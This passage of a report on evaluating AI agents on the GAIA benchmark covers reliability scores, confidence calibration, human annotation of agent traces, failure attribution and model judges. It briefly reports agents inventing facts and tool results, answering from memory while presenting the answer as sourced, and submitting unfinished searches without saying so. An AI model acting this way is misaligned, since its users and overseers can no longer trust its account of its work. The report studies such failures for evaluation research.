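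The second part uses two scores to compare the agent's actions between runs. One compares how often each type of action occurs, and the other compares their order by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. If an agent searches, opens a page and then runs code in one run, and runs the code first in the next, the mix of actions is the same but the order differs. All 15 agents scored higher on the mix than on the order. GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for the mix and 0.53 for the order.

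The third part, resource consistency, is exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over costs, times and calls. GPT-5.5's score of 0.61 corresponds to a typical standard deviation of about half the mean. Most models' resource use became less predictable at GAIA's harder levels.

### Whether agents know when they are right

After each answer, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They assessed these ratings in three ways.

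Calibration measures whether confidence ratings match success rates on average. The method groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, weights the gaps by group size and subtracts the total from 1. An agent that reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated.

Discrimination (AUROC) measures whether the agent is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. If every right answer is paired with every wrong one, it is the share of pairs in which the right answer got the higher rating. An agent that reports 80% for everything may be well calibrated, but its ratings don't help a user decide which answers to check.

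The third measure is based on the Brier score, which responds to both properties. If c is the confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then:

predictability = 1 − the average of (c − y)²

The most accurate agent on GAIA, at 79.2%, scored 0.80 for predictability but only 0.57 for discrimination, where random confidence ratings would score about 0.5. Reporting 79% confidence every time would have raised its predictability score to about 0.84. The next two agents by accuracy would also have done better with a constant rating. GPT-5.5 did better than a constant rating would have, with 0.88 for calibration and 0.76 for discrimination.

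Princeton's analysis of GAIA failures by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, quoted in the forum post *Just how unreliable are generative AI models?*, found that the models often interpreted ambiguous questions differently from run to run. They reported high confidence whichever interpretation they chose and almost never pointed out the ambiguity.

### Faults, changed formats and reworded questions

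Princeton measures robustness by dividing accuracy under changed conditions by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 60% to 48% scores 0.80.

In the **fault test**, software interferes with 20% of the agent's calls to tools and services, mostly by simulating timeouts, server errors and rate limits. Fourteen of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95, and one scored 0.62. However, according to the paper's outline of the code, the software itself retries each affected call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so only about 2% of all calls would return a fault to the agent.

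The **structure test** changes formats while preserving the content. On GAIA, it changes the use of capitals and the format of dates and numbers in the question, adds words such as "please", and rearranges what the tools return. All 15 agents scored at least 0.91.

Scores varied much more on the **rewording test**, from 0.66 to 1.00. GPT-4o wrote five versions of each question in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. GPT-5.5 scored 0.91, which corresponds to a fall in accuracy from 62.8% to about 57%.

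Some of these falls may come from the rewritten questions rather than the agents. GPT-4o was told to preserve all the information, but the paper describes only automatic filtering of its output. One published question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewritten version names France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify them. A rewrite could also drop an instruction such as "without abbreviations", and the official scorer would then reject an answer that fits the new wording.

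### Do accuracy and reliability rank agents alike?

The overall reliability score is a simple average:

reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Predictability here is the Brier-based score alone, while robustness is the average of its three tests. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide rare but severe harm. Including it would have made little difference on GAIA, since every agent scored at least 0.99 on safety.

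The GPT-5.5 row shows the final results from Princeton's *Agent* page for that model. The other rows come from an earlier set of 12 agents, listed in Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA* and *Consistency on GAIA*. These earlier results appear to predate the corrections, so they are best compared only with one another.

| System | Results | Accuracy | Reliability | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
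| GPT-5.5 | Final | 62.8% | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier | 71.5% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| o1 | Earlier | 34.7% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Earlier | 20.0% | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

GPT-4 Turbo ranked above OpenAI's o1 on reliability despite answering far fewer questions correctly. Of the 12 agents, o1 was the most consistent but the least robust, and its overall score does not reflect either result.

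Princeton's final HAL results for all 15 agents show a similar pattern. The rankings by accuracy and by reliability broadly agree, with a rank correlation of about 0.7, and the four most accurate agents are also the four most reliable. But one agent with 25.7% accuracy has a reliability of 0.82, above GPT-5.5's 0.79. Few users would prefer that agent, since GPT-5.5 gets more than twice as many questions right. Newer models have also gained more in accuracy than in reliability, and Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

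The equal weights treat consistency, predictability and robustness as equally important to every user. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of the total, the same share as taking similar actions in each run. Giving these two the same weight suits GAIA poorly, because the benchmark deliberately accepts any route to the answer. An agent that switches to another source when its usual one is unavailable would lose points. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that varied routes can be useful, and suggest that users choose their own weights or leave out the score for similar actions.

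The weighting affects which agent ranks first. The agent at the top of the reliability ranking has 68.5% accuracy but scores 0.77 on the rewording measure, so its accuracy falls to about 53% on reworded questions. If the composite averaged only outcome consistency, predictability and rewording, that agent would drop to fourth.

### Estimating how many questions a system can reliably answer

An average success rate doesn't show how many questions a system answers reliably. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, an expanded version of a 2025 workshop paper, Kher, Wu and colleagues estimate that number directly. They tested GPT-5.4 nano, a small model with web search, on 27 GAIA questions.

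Their method starts with a range of plausible success rates for each question, described by a beta distribution with parameters α and β. After r successes in n runs, the updated distribution is:

Beta(α + r, β + n − r)

If every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first (α = β = 1), ten successes in ten runs give a 69% probability that the true rate is above 0.9, and nine successes give 30%. Adding these probabilities across the questions gives the expected number of questions that the system solves more than 90% of the time.

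In a single run, GPT-5.4 nano answered 17 of the 27 questions (63%) correctly. Its average success rate, estimated from repeated runs, was about 54%. The most likely number of questions with a success rate above 90% was six, and there was at least one question the model almost never answered correctly.

The figures 17 and six measure different things. A question that the model solves 60% of the time will often pass in a single run but should not count among the six. Comparing 63% with 54% is fairer, although the single run always took the most likely next word and the repeated runs used random sampling. The count of six also depends on the 0.9 threshold and on how many runs the researchers made, since even a perfect record over ten runs leaves considerable doubt about the true success rate.

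Repeated runs are expensive, so Kher and colleagues also developed a method for choosing which question to run next. If F is the current probability that a question's success rate is 0.9 or lower, the question adds F(1 − F) to the uncertainty of the total. The method picks the question whose next run should reduce this uncertainty most, so it uses few runs on questions whose success rates are clearly above or below 0.9. On GAIA and a test of simulated household tasks, it needed 43–44% fewer runs on average than giving every question the same number.

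### Consistently wrong, or right without support

A system can fail in the same way every time. Before Princeton repaired its scaffold, the scaffold failed on every Excel question, and more runs would only have confirmed the failure. *Why Deep Research Agents Fail*, from Atla, a company that sells evaluation tools, describes GAIA questions that an agent failed in all ten runs, although Atla had confirmed that they were solvable. Such failures are easier to investigate than random ones because a developer can reproduce them. Voting among several runs can't fix them, however, because all the answers would be wrong, whether they were the same or different.

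A system can also be right every time for reasons that would not help it with a new question. A model that has memorised the answer, or an agent that looks it up in an online copy of the validation set, would score 1 for outcome consistency and could truthfully report high confidence. Five runs that all end in "90" don't show whether the agent opened the clinical trial's page.

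## What human experts find when they read the traces

A person who reads a trace can see how the agent reached its answer. In 2025, Deshpande and colleagues at the evaluation company Patronus AI released TRAIL, a public collection of 148 traces that people had read and annotated. Of these, 117 come from GAIA and 31 from SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix software bugs.

The GAIA traces record Hugging Face's Open Deep Research working on text-only questions, with OpenAI's o3-mini as both the manager and the search agent. A single coding agent produced the SWE-bench traces.

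### How the annotators worked

Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging read each trace span by span. A span is one logged operation, such as a model call or a tool call. For every error, they recorded the span, the category, the evidence in the log, a description and the impact (low, medium or high).

The 20 categories fall into three groups:

- **Reasoning:** invented facts, invented tool results, irrelevant searches, misread tool output, misunderstood tasks, the wrong choice of tool, badly formatted output and ignored instructions.
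- **System execution:** wrongly defined tools, a faulty environment, four kinds of failed request to an outside service, exhausted memory and timeouts.
- **Planning and coordination:** forgotten context, excessive tool calls, drift away from the goal and poor coordination of subtasks.

Machine-learning researchers then checked the annotations in four rounds. In 33 GAIA traces, they changed the labels on 5.3% of the spans, most often for invented facts, excessive tool calls and irrelevant searches. Deshpande and colleagues treat this as high agreement between annotators, but the reviewers were revising existing labels, which is weaker evidence of agreement than two independent readings would be. Only 383 of the 977 GAIA spans contain an error, so agreement per span can also look high even if people often disagree about the errors.

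The annotators did not check facts against sources outside the trace. If a search agent accurately copied a wrong number from a web page, the run would have looked sound to them.

### The 570 errors in the GAIA traces

An appendix to the TRAIL paper lists 579 errors in 118 GAIA traces. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), mostly from the data company Snowflake, count 570 in 117 traces, or about five per trace. They also assigned each error to one or more of six aspects of an agent's work. Two people did this independently and a third checked the result. The table gives totals from their figures.

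| Aspect | What counts as an error | Low impact | Medium | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | A claim without support, or an ignored instruction | 65 | 48 | 147 | 260 |
| Execution efficiency | Wasted or repeated work | 59 | 111 | 89 | 259 |
| Tool calling | Bad inputs, or misread results | 45 | 89 | 123 | 257 |
| Tool selection | The wrong tool, or none where one was needed | 26 | 50 | 121 | 197 |
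| Plan adherence | Failure to carry out the plan | 5 | 28 | 93 | 126 |
| Plan quality | A poor plan | 4 | 17 | 10 | 31 |
| All errors, each counted once | | 120 | 180 | 270 | 570 |

The annotators rated nearly half of the errors as high-impact. Errors in the plans themselves were rare. Failures to carry out the plan were less common than most other kinds of error, but 74% of them were rated high-impact, compared with 34% of efficiency errors.

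Across all of TRAIL, including SWE-bench, badly formatted output and ignored instructions made up 42% of the errors. Part of that share comes from the SWE-bench runs, where the researchers had added restrictions, such as limits on output length, to provoke mistakes. Some of these errors are trivial, as in one GAIA example where an agent left out the marker that should close a plan.

Neither paper separates runs with right answers from runs with wrong ones. Even so, errors must be common in successful runs, because the annotators found at least one error in 114 of the 117 GAIA traces. If the system answered only a fifth of the questions correctly, about 23 runs were correct, and at least 20 of those contained an error. A fifth is a cautious guess, since the same scaffold scored 28% with DeepSeek V3 in Princeton's tests. This reasoning would fail only if the researchers had picked mostly failed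 runs, which they don't say they did.

An error in a trace is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the answer is wrong. To find out which errors matter, somebody would have to mark the 117 answers with the official scorer and compare the error rates in runs with right and wrong answers. That would take little work, since experts have already done the most laborious part, reading the traces.

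The labels are also incomplete, so the figure of 570 is a minimum. Jia and colleagues used six specialised judges to find errors and, while checking the results by hand, noticed that the judges had flagged genuine errors that the annotators had missed. Together, the judges found 95% of the 281 labelled errors in half of the GAIA traces, compared with 55% for a single judge. Models had done badly in an earlier test, where Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of eight, scored 18% on the GAIA traces when it had to give both the category and the location of errors.

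### One error from the plan to the answer

One annotated GAIA run concerned a statistic from Girls Who Code, an organisation that teaches programming. The manager had to find how many years the share of women among computer scientists took to fall by 13 percentage points from 37%. Jia and colleagues reproduce the annotator's label, which follows the error to the end of the run:

1. **The plan.** The manager planned to check the figures with a search.
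2. **The missing handoff.** At the point where it should have relied on the search agent, the manager wrote that it recalled the statistic. Women had made up 37% of computer scientists, "or computer science graduates", in the 1980s, and the share had dropped to 24% over three decades.
3. **The inference.** From this the manager concluded that the change had taken 30 years.
4. **The answer.** It described its source as a "well-circulated statistic" and submitted 30.

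The claim became firmer at each step without any new evidence. At first the manager left open whether the figure described scientists or graduates, and it had only a decade as a starting date, which is too imprecise to give an exact number of years. The final answer mentioned neither uncertainty. The annotator's objection holds whether or not 30 matches the answer key, because the manager never verified the figures.

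A handoff can also fail when the manager attempts it. In an example from Deshpande and colleagues, the manager wrote that it would call the search agent with a detailed task, but its code only printed the task, so the search agent received nothing. The annotator recorded this as a high-impact error in choosing a tool. A manager that carries on after such a mistake has no search results and may invent them.

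Errors can also pass from a search agent to its manager. In a third GAIA run, a search agent planned to go through a list of papers, looking for an author named Yuri and the word "certain". It sent its final report before it had opened every candidate's page. One of the pages it left unopened was for Yuri Kuratov, whose name had appeared in its own search results. The manager depends on that report and can't tell that the search was unfinished unless the search agent discloses it.

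### Which errors need more than one agent

TRAIL covers both single agents and teams, while MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is specific to teams. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST. In an early version, expert annotators studied five open-source frameworks on 150 tasks, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The work later grew to more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks, according to Hugging Face's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*.

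MAST sorts failures into 14 modes in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that 42% of failures are faults in the system's specification, 37% are misalignment between agents and 21% are faults in checking the result. These percentages combine data from several frameworks, so they can't serve as error rates for GAIA.

The second group, misalignment between agents, includes more than teamwork problems. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a paper on investigation agents, defines most of the modes and gives a percentage for each. In its figures, which are not specific to GAIA either, this group accounts for 32.3% of failures. Agents whose actions contradict their stated reasoning make up the largest part, 13.2 points, and agents that stray from the task make up another 7.4 points. Both can happen to an agent working alone. Withholding information from another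 agent and ignoring another agent's input together make up only 2.7 points.

Atla studied failed runs of Open Deep Research on text-only Level 1 questions. Its researchers described the errors freely and then grouped them into types, which a separate group of annotators applied step by step. The most common problem was a missing tool call, such as failing to scroll down a page to the relevant information. Faulty logic and invented information were also frequent. About 10% of the errors fitted none of the types. Only one type, in which one agent passes wrong information to another, was unique to teams of agents.

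| Error list | Needs a second agent | Can also happen to a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIL | Poor coordination of subtasks between agents | Invented facts, misread tool output, forgotten context |
| MAST | Withholding information, ignoring another agent's input | Repeating steps, straying from the task, stopping early, failing to verify |
| Atla | Passing wrong information to another agent | Missing tool calls, faulty logic, invented information |

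A single agent can make most of the listed errors. A second agent can still make them worse, because when the search agent invents a number, the manager receives it as a research finding.

Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models won't be enough to remove these failures. In a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they argue that good design "requires organizational understanding", since even capable individuals fail in a badly organised group. Their own experiments give this limited support. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* reports that clearer roles and better orchestration weren't enough either. On GAIA, Fu and colleagues also gained more from a stronger model than from their best team design.

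The lists also use the same words differently. Atla calls planning errors the most common kind, whereas Jia and colleagues put only 31 of 570 errors under plan quality. Much of this difference arises because Atla counts a skipped tool call as a planning error, while Jia and colleagues would put it under tool selection or plan adherence. A developer who looked only at the headings might rewrite the planning instructions when the agent had failed to follow them.

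### Naming the agent and step that caused a failure

Developers can't tell from a list of errors which one to fix first. Failure attribution is the task of naming the agent and the step that caused a run to fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed it as a research problem in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* and built a dataset for it called Who&When.

The dataset contains 184 failed runs, 128 on GAIA questions and the rest on AssistantBench. In 126 of the 184 runs, a program assembled a team of GPT-4o agents for the specific question, and these runs last at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Microsoft's Magentic-One and last up to 130 steps.

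Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success:

step t is decisive if the run failed, but would have succeeded with a correct action at step t

If a run has several decisive mistakes, the formal definition selects the earliest. Under their written guidelines, annotators instead choose the agent most responsible for the failure, and then one of that agent's steps. If several agents made mistakes, annotators choose the one whose mistake was most serious, and if no agent made an obvious mistake, they must still choose one. The most serious mistake need not be the earliest decisive one, so the labels may not always match the definition.

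Three experts divided the runs among themselves, and each flagged the labels they were unsure of, between 15% and 30% of their share. They discussed these labels until they all agreed, and then each checked another's work. The final labels represent a consensus, but the procedure does not measure how often two experts would have chosen the same step independently.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o to identify the source of a failure. GPT-4o read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time until it found an error, or repeatedly narrowed the log to the half it judged more likely to contain the error. The table averages the results over both kinds of system and over tests with and without the correct answer given to GPT-4o.

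| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole log clearly helped to identify the agent. Even the best method was barely better than chance at identifying the step, and all three had near-zero step accuracy on the longest Magentic-One logs. Combining the first two methods raised step accuracy on Magentic-One to 12.3%, but used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the whole log once.

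The methods did better in aggregate. Across all the Magentic-One failures, each method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible. A developer deciding which agent to improve could use that result even though many individual verdicts were wrong.

### Whether a failure has one decisive step

Atla's annotators looked for something slightly different, the step after which the agent could no longer recover. They agreed on its position with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.8, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa that allows for more than two annotators, and they usually chose exactly the same step. This is the best evidence that a failure can have a clear turning point, though it comes from Level 1 questions, the easiest in GAIA.

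Experts can agree on where a run became hopeless and still disagree on what caused it. Suppose the manager leaves the dates out of its request for the clinical trial, the search agent opens the wrong trial, and the manager then accepts a report that contains no dates. A correct action at any of the three steps could have led to the right answer, 90. The formal rule in Who&When selects the first step as the cause, and Atla's rule selects the last. Both steps are the manager's, but the first fault is in writing the request and the last is in checking the report.

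Some failures have no decisive step. Suppose the search agent copies the trial's planned enrollment instead of the actual one, and the manager adds the word "participants" to its answer. Correcting only the number would give "90 participants", which the official scorer rejects, and correcting only the wording would leave the number wrong.

The definition also leaves open what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues say that the later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make the first mistake decisive in every failed run, however harmless it was, because everything after it would go right. If the agents instead continue as they normally would, the outcome is partly a matter of chance. A step's effect is then a difference between two probabilities:

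effect of step t = P(success if step t is corrected) − P(success if it is not)

To measure this, researchers would have to restart the run from that step many times, with and without the correction, but Who&When's annotators had only the original logs.

The closest thing to such a test on GAIA is an experiment by Atla in which people could step in during a run and correct the agent. The success rate rose from 58.6% to 78.6%, while two models in the same role made almost no difference. The gain suggests many failures can be repaired during a run. But Atla says it chose questions the agent had failed in all ten earlier attempts, which doesn't fit a starting rate of 58.6%. Atla also doesn't report how many corrections a run needed, so the result can't show that one was enough.

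*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failure because causes often interact. Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) still recommend finding the "responsible step" in *Beyond Fluency*, a position paper without experiments. They also propose recording the position of the first error in each run. That measure could mislead if applied to TRAIL's labels, because a missing marker at the end of the first plan would count as the first error even if the run went wrong much later.

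### Learning from successful runs

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) allows any number of steps to be responsible for a run's failure. A step counts if the action was wrong given what the agent knew, nobody corrected it later, and it contributed to the failure. This definition doesn't require showing that correcting that one step would have made the run succeed.

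Their method, OAT, learns only from successful runs, so its training needs no expert labels. It turns each step into a vector taken from inside a language model and learns how these vectors normally change over the course of a success. In a failed run, it predicts the vector for each step and compares it with the real one:

anomaly score of step t = ‖actual vector − predicted vector‖²

OAT then flags either a fixed number of the highest-scoring steps or every step that scores above a threshold. The threshold comes from the scores of other successful runs.

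Yeh and colleagues trained OAT on 100 successful runs from MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, and compared it with methods that prompt large models, including GPT-5. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of flagged steps that are real errors with the share of real errors that are flagged. OAT's F1 was 20% higher on failed runs from MCP-Atlas and 7% higher on Who&When, and it ran 200 to 5,000 times faster. The second result is more relevant here because Who&When consists mostly of GAIA questions. Neither gain can be compared with the 14.2% in the earlier study, which gave credit only for naming one particular step.

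OAT flags unusual steps, so it may flag a clever way round a problem and miss a common mistake. If successful GAIA runs contain as many errors as TRAIL's totals imply, a method trained on those runs will learn to treat some errors as normal. That would be an advantage when the error is a missing plan marker. It would be a drawback when an agent habitually answers from memory and is often right, because the habit would still look normal in a run where the remembered answer was wrong.

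### What expert reading costs and what it leaves out

TRAIL's annotators took about 30 minutes to read a GAIA trace and earned $12.66 for it. With the four rounds of checking, each trace took about 110 minutes. The raw logs averaged 287,000 tokens, and the longest had 7.5 million. The Who&When experts spent 84 hours on 184 runs, or about 27 minutes per run, and sometimes had to visit the websites to check whether the information had been there.

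At these rates, people can read only a small sample of traces. Princeton's reliability study involved 12,375 GAIA runs. Reading every trace once at TRAIL's pace would take about 6,200 hours and cost about $157,000, before any checking.

The effort of annotation also affects which runs people read. Zhang and colleagues included only 30 of Magentic-One's GAIA runs because the logs were long and complicated to annotate. The dataset therefore has few long runs by an elaborate team, where coordination probably matters most.

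A larger collection is now available from *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* by Wang, Feng and colleagues, with 2,790 runs from two agent frameworks and three models. The tasks include GAIA's validation set, according to a summary on the site HyperAI.

The models in the older datasets are out of date. TRAIL's GAIA runs used o3-mini, from January 2025, and the Who&When agent teams used a version of GPT-4o from 2024. Princeton's page *HF Open Deep Research* lists 15 models that have since run in the scaffold TRAIL used, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models may make fewer formatting mistakes and different reasoning mistakes, so TRAIL's proportions may not hold for them. Experts could check this by annotating a sample of the newer runs with TRAIL's categories.

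Experts would still have to agree first on what counts as an error. TRAIL's annotators marked excessive tool calls as errors, and 259 of the 570 GAIA errors involve wasted or repeated work. Under the Who&When guidelines, annotators should not be too strict, and should blame an agent that made a mistake ahead of one that only did redundant work. GAIA accepts any route to the answer. If an agent looks up the clinical trial twice and submits the correct answer, 90, it has made an error by TRAIL's standard but not by GAIA's.

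## How far model judges of reasoning agree with people

A model judge grades the reasoning in a run by scoring the trace against a rubric, a written description of what each score means, and giving reasons for the score. Some judges also receive the correct answer. If the rubric takes that answer into account, the score may add little information beyond final-answer accuracy.

### A process score tied to the answer

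*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared four protocols, or sets of rules for exchanging messages between agents. The GAIA runs used the same model, prompts and agent roles, and differed only in the protocol. A model judge then graded each run.

The judge receives the question, the correct answer, the system's final answer, a short summary and the full log of messages and tool calls. Its prompt tells it to rely mainly on the log. It returns a verdict on whether the answer is right and a separate quality score from 1 to 5, using this rubric:

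| Score | Final answer | Process |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Correct | Clear, complete communication, efficient use of tools, checked results |
| 4 | Correct | Minor inefficiencies or small omissions |
| 3 | Wrong | Solid reasoning, but a late error or omission |
| 2 | Not specified | Incomplete or incorrect communication, misused tools |
| 1 | Not specified | No meaningful communication, invented tool use or irrelevant work |

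According to the prompt, a good process can earn a high score even if the answer is wrong, but the rubric caps such a run at 3. If the answer key were wrong, a system that researched the question perfectly could score at most 3.

A judge that scores reasoning higher when the final answer is right affects comparisons between systems. Suppose two systems reason equally well on every question, and the judge gives each right answer 5 and each wrong answer 3. A system with 60% accuracy would average 4.2 for quality and one with 40% would average 3.8, a difference due entirely to their answers.

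In the actual results, the protocol A2A had the highest average quality, 2.51, followed by Agora with 2.33. Under the same assumption, a nine-percentage-point difference in accuracy would be enough to produce that lead. But the quality score doesn't only reflect accuracy, since the protocol ANP came second for successful tasks and last for quality. Du and colleagues could distinguish the two more clearly by reporting average quality separately for right and wrong answers.

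Even with a neutral rubric, a model judge that sees from the answer key that the final answer is wrong may blame a harmless step for the error. Withholding the key removes this source of bias, but then the judge can't use the key to catch a wrong number.

### Six judges without an answer key

Jia and colleagues did not give their model judges the answer key. They sorted the TRAIL errors into six aspects of an agent's work, and their framework, Goal-Plan-Action, uses a separate judge for each aspect. All six judges were Claude Sonnet 4 with different instructions.

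Each prompt defines one aspect, describes how Open Deep Research's manager and search agent work together, and gives one or two examples of errors. The examples for logical consistency include the Girls Who Code statistic that the manager recalled instead of looking up. The plan-quality judge must not mention what the agents did after making the plan, or the final answer. A good plan should therefore score well even if the run fails.

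The researchers split the 117 GAIA traces at random into 58 for developing the judges and 59 for testing them. The test traces contain 281 labelled errors. Three people read the judges' reports and decided whether the reports mentioned each error and cited the right place in the trace.

The six judges found nearly all of these errors and located 241 of them (86%). A single judge given the same description of the system located 138 (49%). The results by severity imply that the six judges found all 129 high-impact errors and missed 11 of the 57 low-impact ones.

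These detection rates depend on how generously the checker matches a judge's report to a label. Human checkers credited the tool-calling judge with catching 96.9% of the errors in its area. When the researchers used another language model as the checker, the rate for the same prompt was only 78.6%.

False alarms matter too, because a judge that flagged every step would also find every error. The study reports precision, normally the share of a judge's reports that are correct, but the published figures for all six judges match a calculation that covers only the 281 labelled errors. For example, the tool-selection judge flagged 156 of these, 101 of which concerned tool selection. Its precision of 65% is therefore the share of flagged errors that were of the right type, and doesn't show how often the judge reported an error where none existed.

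### Agreement with human scores

Each judge also gave every trace a score from 0 to 3. One person scored the same traces for each aspect, and another checked the scores. The prompts define 0 and 3 strictly but distinguish 1 from 2 only loosely, so Jia and colleagues also compared the scores with 1 and 2 treated as one group. They call the share of traces that the judge and the person placed in the same group "bucketed accuracy".

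The table shows the results on the test traces. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how consistently the judge scored the same trace in five runs. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Within one point of the person | Same group as the person | Correlation with the person | Cohen's kappa | Consistency over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consistency | 98.3% | 88.1% | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
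| Tool selection | 96.2% | 86.8% | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Plan adherence | 98.3% | 86.4% | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Tool calling | 94.1% | 72.5% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Plan quality | 96.6% | 69.5% | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Execution efficiency | 94.9% | 35.6% | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.93 |

The judges for plan adherence and tool selection did well on every measure of agreement. Their bucketed accuracies correspond to 51 of 59 traces for plan adherence and 46 of 53 for tool selection.

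The efficiency judge put only 21 of 59 traces in the same group as the person, although 56 of its scores were within one point. Most of its misses must have been just across a group boundary, such as a 2 where the person gave a 3. This kind of error affects correlation less than exact agreement. A judge that always scored one point below the person would have a perfect correlation and no exact matches.

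Jia and colleagues suggest that the efficiency judge scored too low because it sometimes flagged errors unrelated to efficiency. That is probably only part of the explanation, because about 24% of the labelled errors it flagged belonged to other aspects, compared with 48% for the plan-adherence judge, which agreed with people much better. The rubric may also be stricter than the person was. A run gets the top score only if the agent performs every relevant action exactly once, and the judge is prompted to be critical, whereas a person might overlook one repeated page visit.

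The efficiency judge was the most consistent of the six, giving nearly the same score each time, but that score usually fell in a different group from the person's. A developer who tested the judges only by running them repeatedly would have thought this one was the best.

### How Cohen's kappa corrects for chance

A high percentage of agreement can be misleading when most traces are alike. Suppose a person and a judge each label 100 traces as sound or unsound, with these invented results:

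| | Judge says sound | Judge says unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person says sound** | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| **Person says unsound** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 75 + 5 = 80 traces, or 80%. To find the agreement expected by chance, imagine that they assign the same numbers of labels without looking at the traces. Both would say "sound" on 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of traces and "unsound" on 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%, which makes 74% in total. Kappa is therefore:

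κ = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.06 / 0.26 = 0.23

The low kappa reflects a real weakness in the judge, which found only 5 of the 20 unsound traces. A judge that called every trace sound would also agree with the person 80% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

Kappa also depends on the share of traces judged sound. If the person and the judge each called half the traces sound, 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60. Kappas from different studies are therefore hard to compare without the underlying tables of judgments.

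On a scale with several scores, ordinary kappa treats a difference of one point as no better than a difference of three. Weighted kappa gives larger differences a larger penalty:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

The efficiency judge's kappa of 0.76 looks incompatible with its bucketed accuracy of 35.6%. Ordinary kappa can't exceed the share of exact agreement, so if 0.76 is an ordinary kappa, the two figures can't come from the same comparison. A weighted kappa could explain the gap, since most of the judge's misses were small, but Jia and colleagues don't say which kind they used. Their appendix also describes three people scoring the traces, whereas the main text describes one scorer and a checker.

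The logical-consistency judge has the opposite pattern, with the highest bucketed accuracy and one of the lowest kappas. This could happen if most traces belonged in one group, as in the invented example. Until the researchers publish the full table of scores for each judge, readers can't tell which measure ranks the judges more fairly.

### Why ClawTrack reports higher agreement

In *ClawTrack*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a kappa of 0.851 for agreement between a model judge and people. ClawTrack is a benchmark of 320 office, travel, finance and other tasks. Half are adapted from earlier benchmarks, including GAIA, but the kappa doesn't measure agreement on GAIA itself.

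The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scores one turn at a time and sees the conversation only up to that turn. This protects it from judging an early step by how the run ended. It gives four scores between 0 and 1, for goal alignment (g), efficiency (e), use of information (i) and checking of results (v). The turn's process score is:

process score = g × (0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v)

In one published run, an agent had to find a university paper and work out the volume of a fish bag. On its third turn it opened an irrelevant page, and the judge gave it 0.3 for goal alignment, 0.1 for efficiency, 0.2 for use of information and 0.5 for checking. The turn's score was the goal alignment mark multiplied by the weighted sum of the other three, or 0.3 × (0.04 + 0.08 + 0.10) = 0.066.

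The agent recovered and answered correctly, but the detour lowered its average from about 0.78 to 0.66. GAIA would have given this run full marks. The agent deserved such a low score for that turn only if it had reason, before opening the page, to expect it to be irrelevant.

To test the judge against people, the researchers had three experts score 50 turns from 25 tasks on the same four dimensions. The judge's 200 scores had a correlation of 0.912 with the average of the experts' scores, and the experts' agreement with one another had a kappa of 0.874. Several features of the test could help explain these high figures.

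The judge and the experts used the same detailed rubric for each task. In a task about reconciling sales records, an agent gets a low efficiency score if it takes ten or more turns on a job that needs three or four. Two readers can easily agree on how to apply such a rule even if the rule is wrong. The rubrics also draw on a reference solution, so on GAIA they could penalise agents that reach the answer by other valid routes.

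Wu and colleagues also had four language models grade the same runs and found an average correlation of 0.81 between the models' scores. They conclude that the rubrics, not each model's own preferences, determine the scores. That is plausible, but they don't report how well the models agree without the rubrics.

The 200 scores aren't independent, because four come from each turn and two turns come from each task. Treating the 50 turns as the sample gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.85 to 0.95 for the correlation. The agreement is strong even at the lower end, but it was measured on single turns. Jia and colleagues asked their judges to give one score to a whole trace, which requires weighing many good and bad steps against each other.

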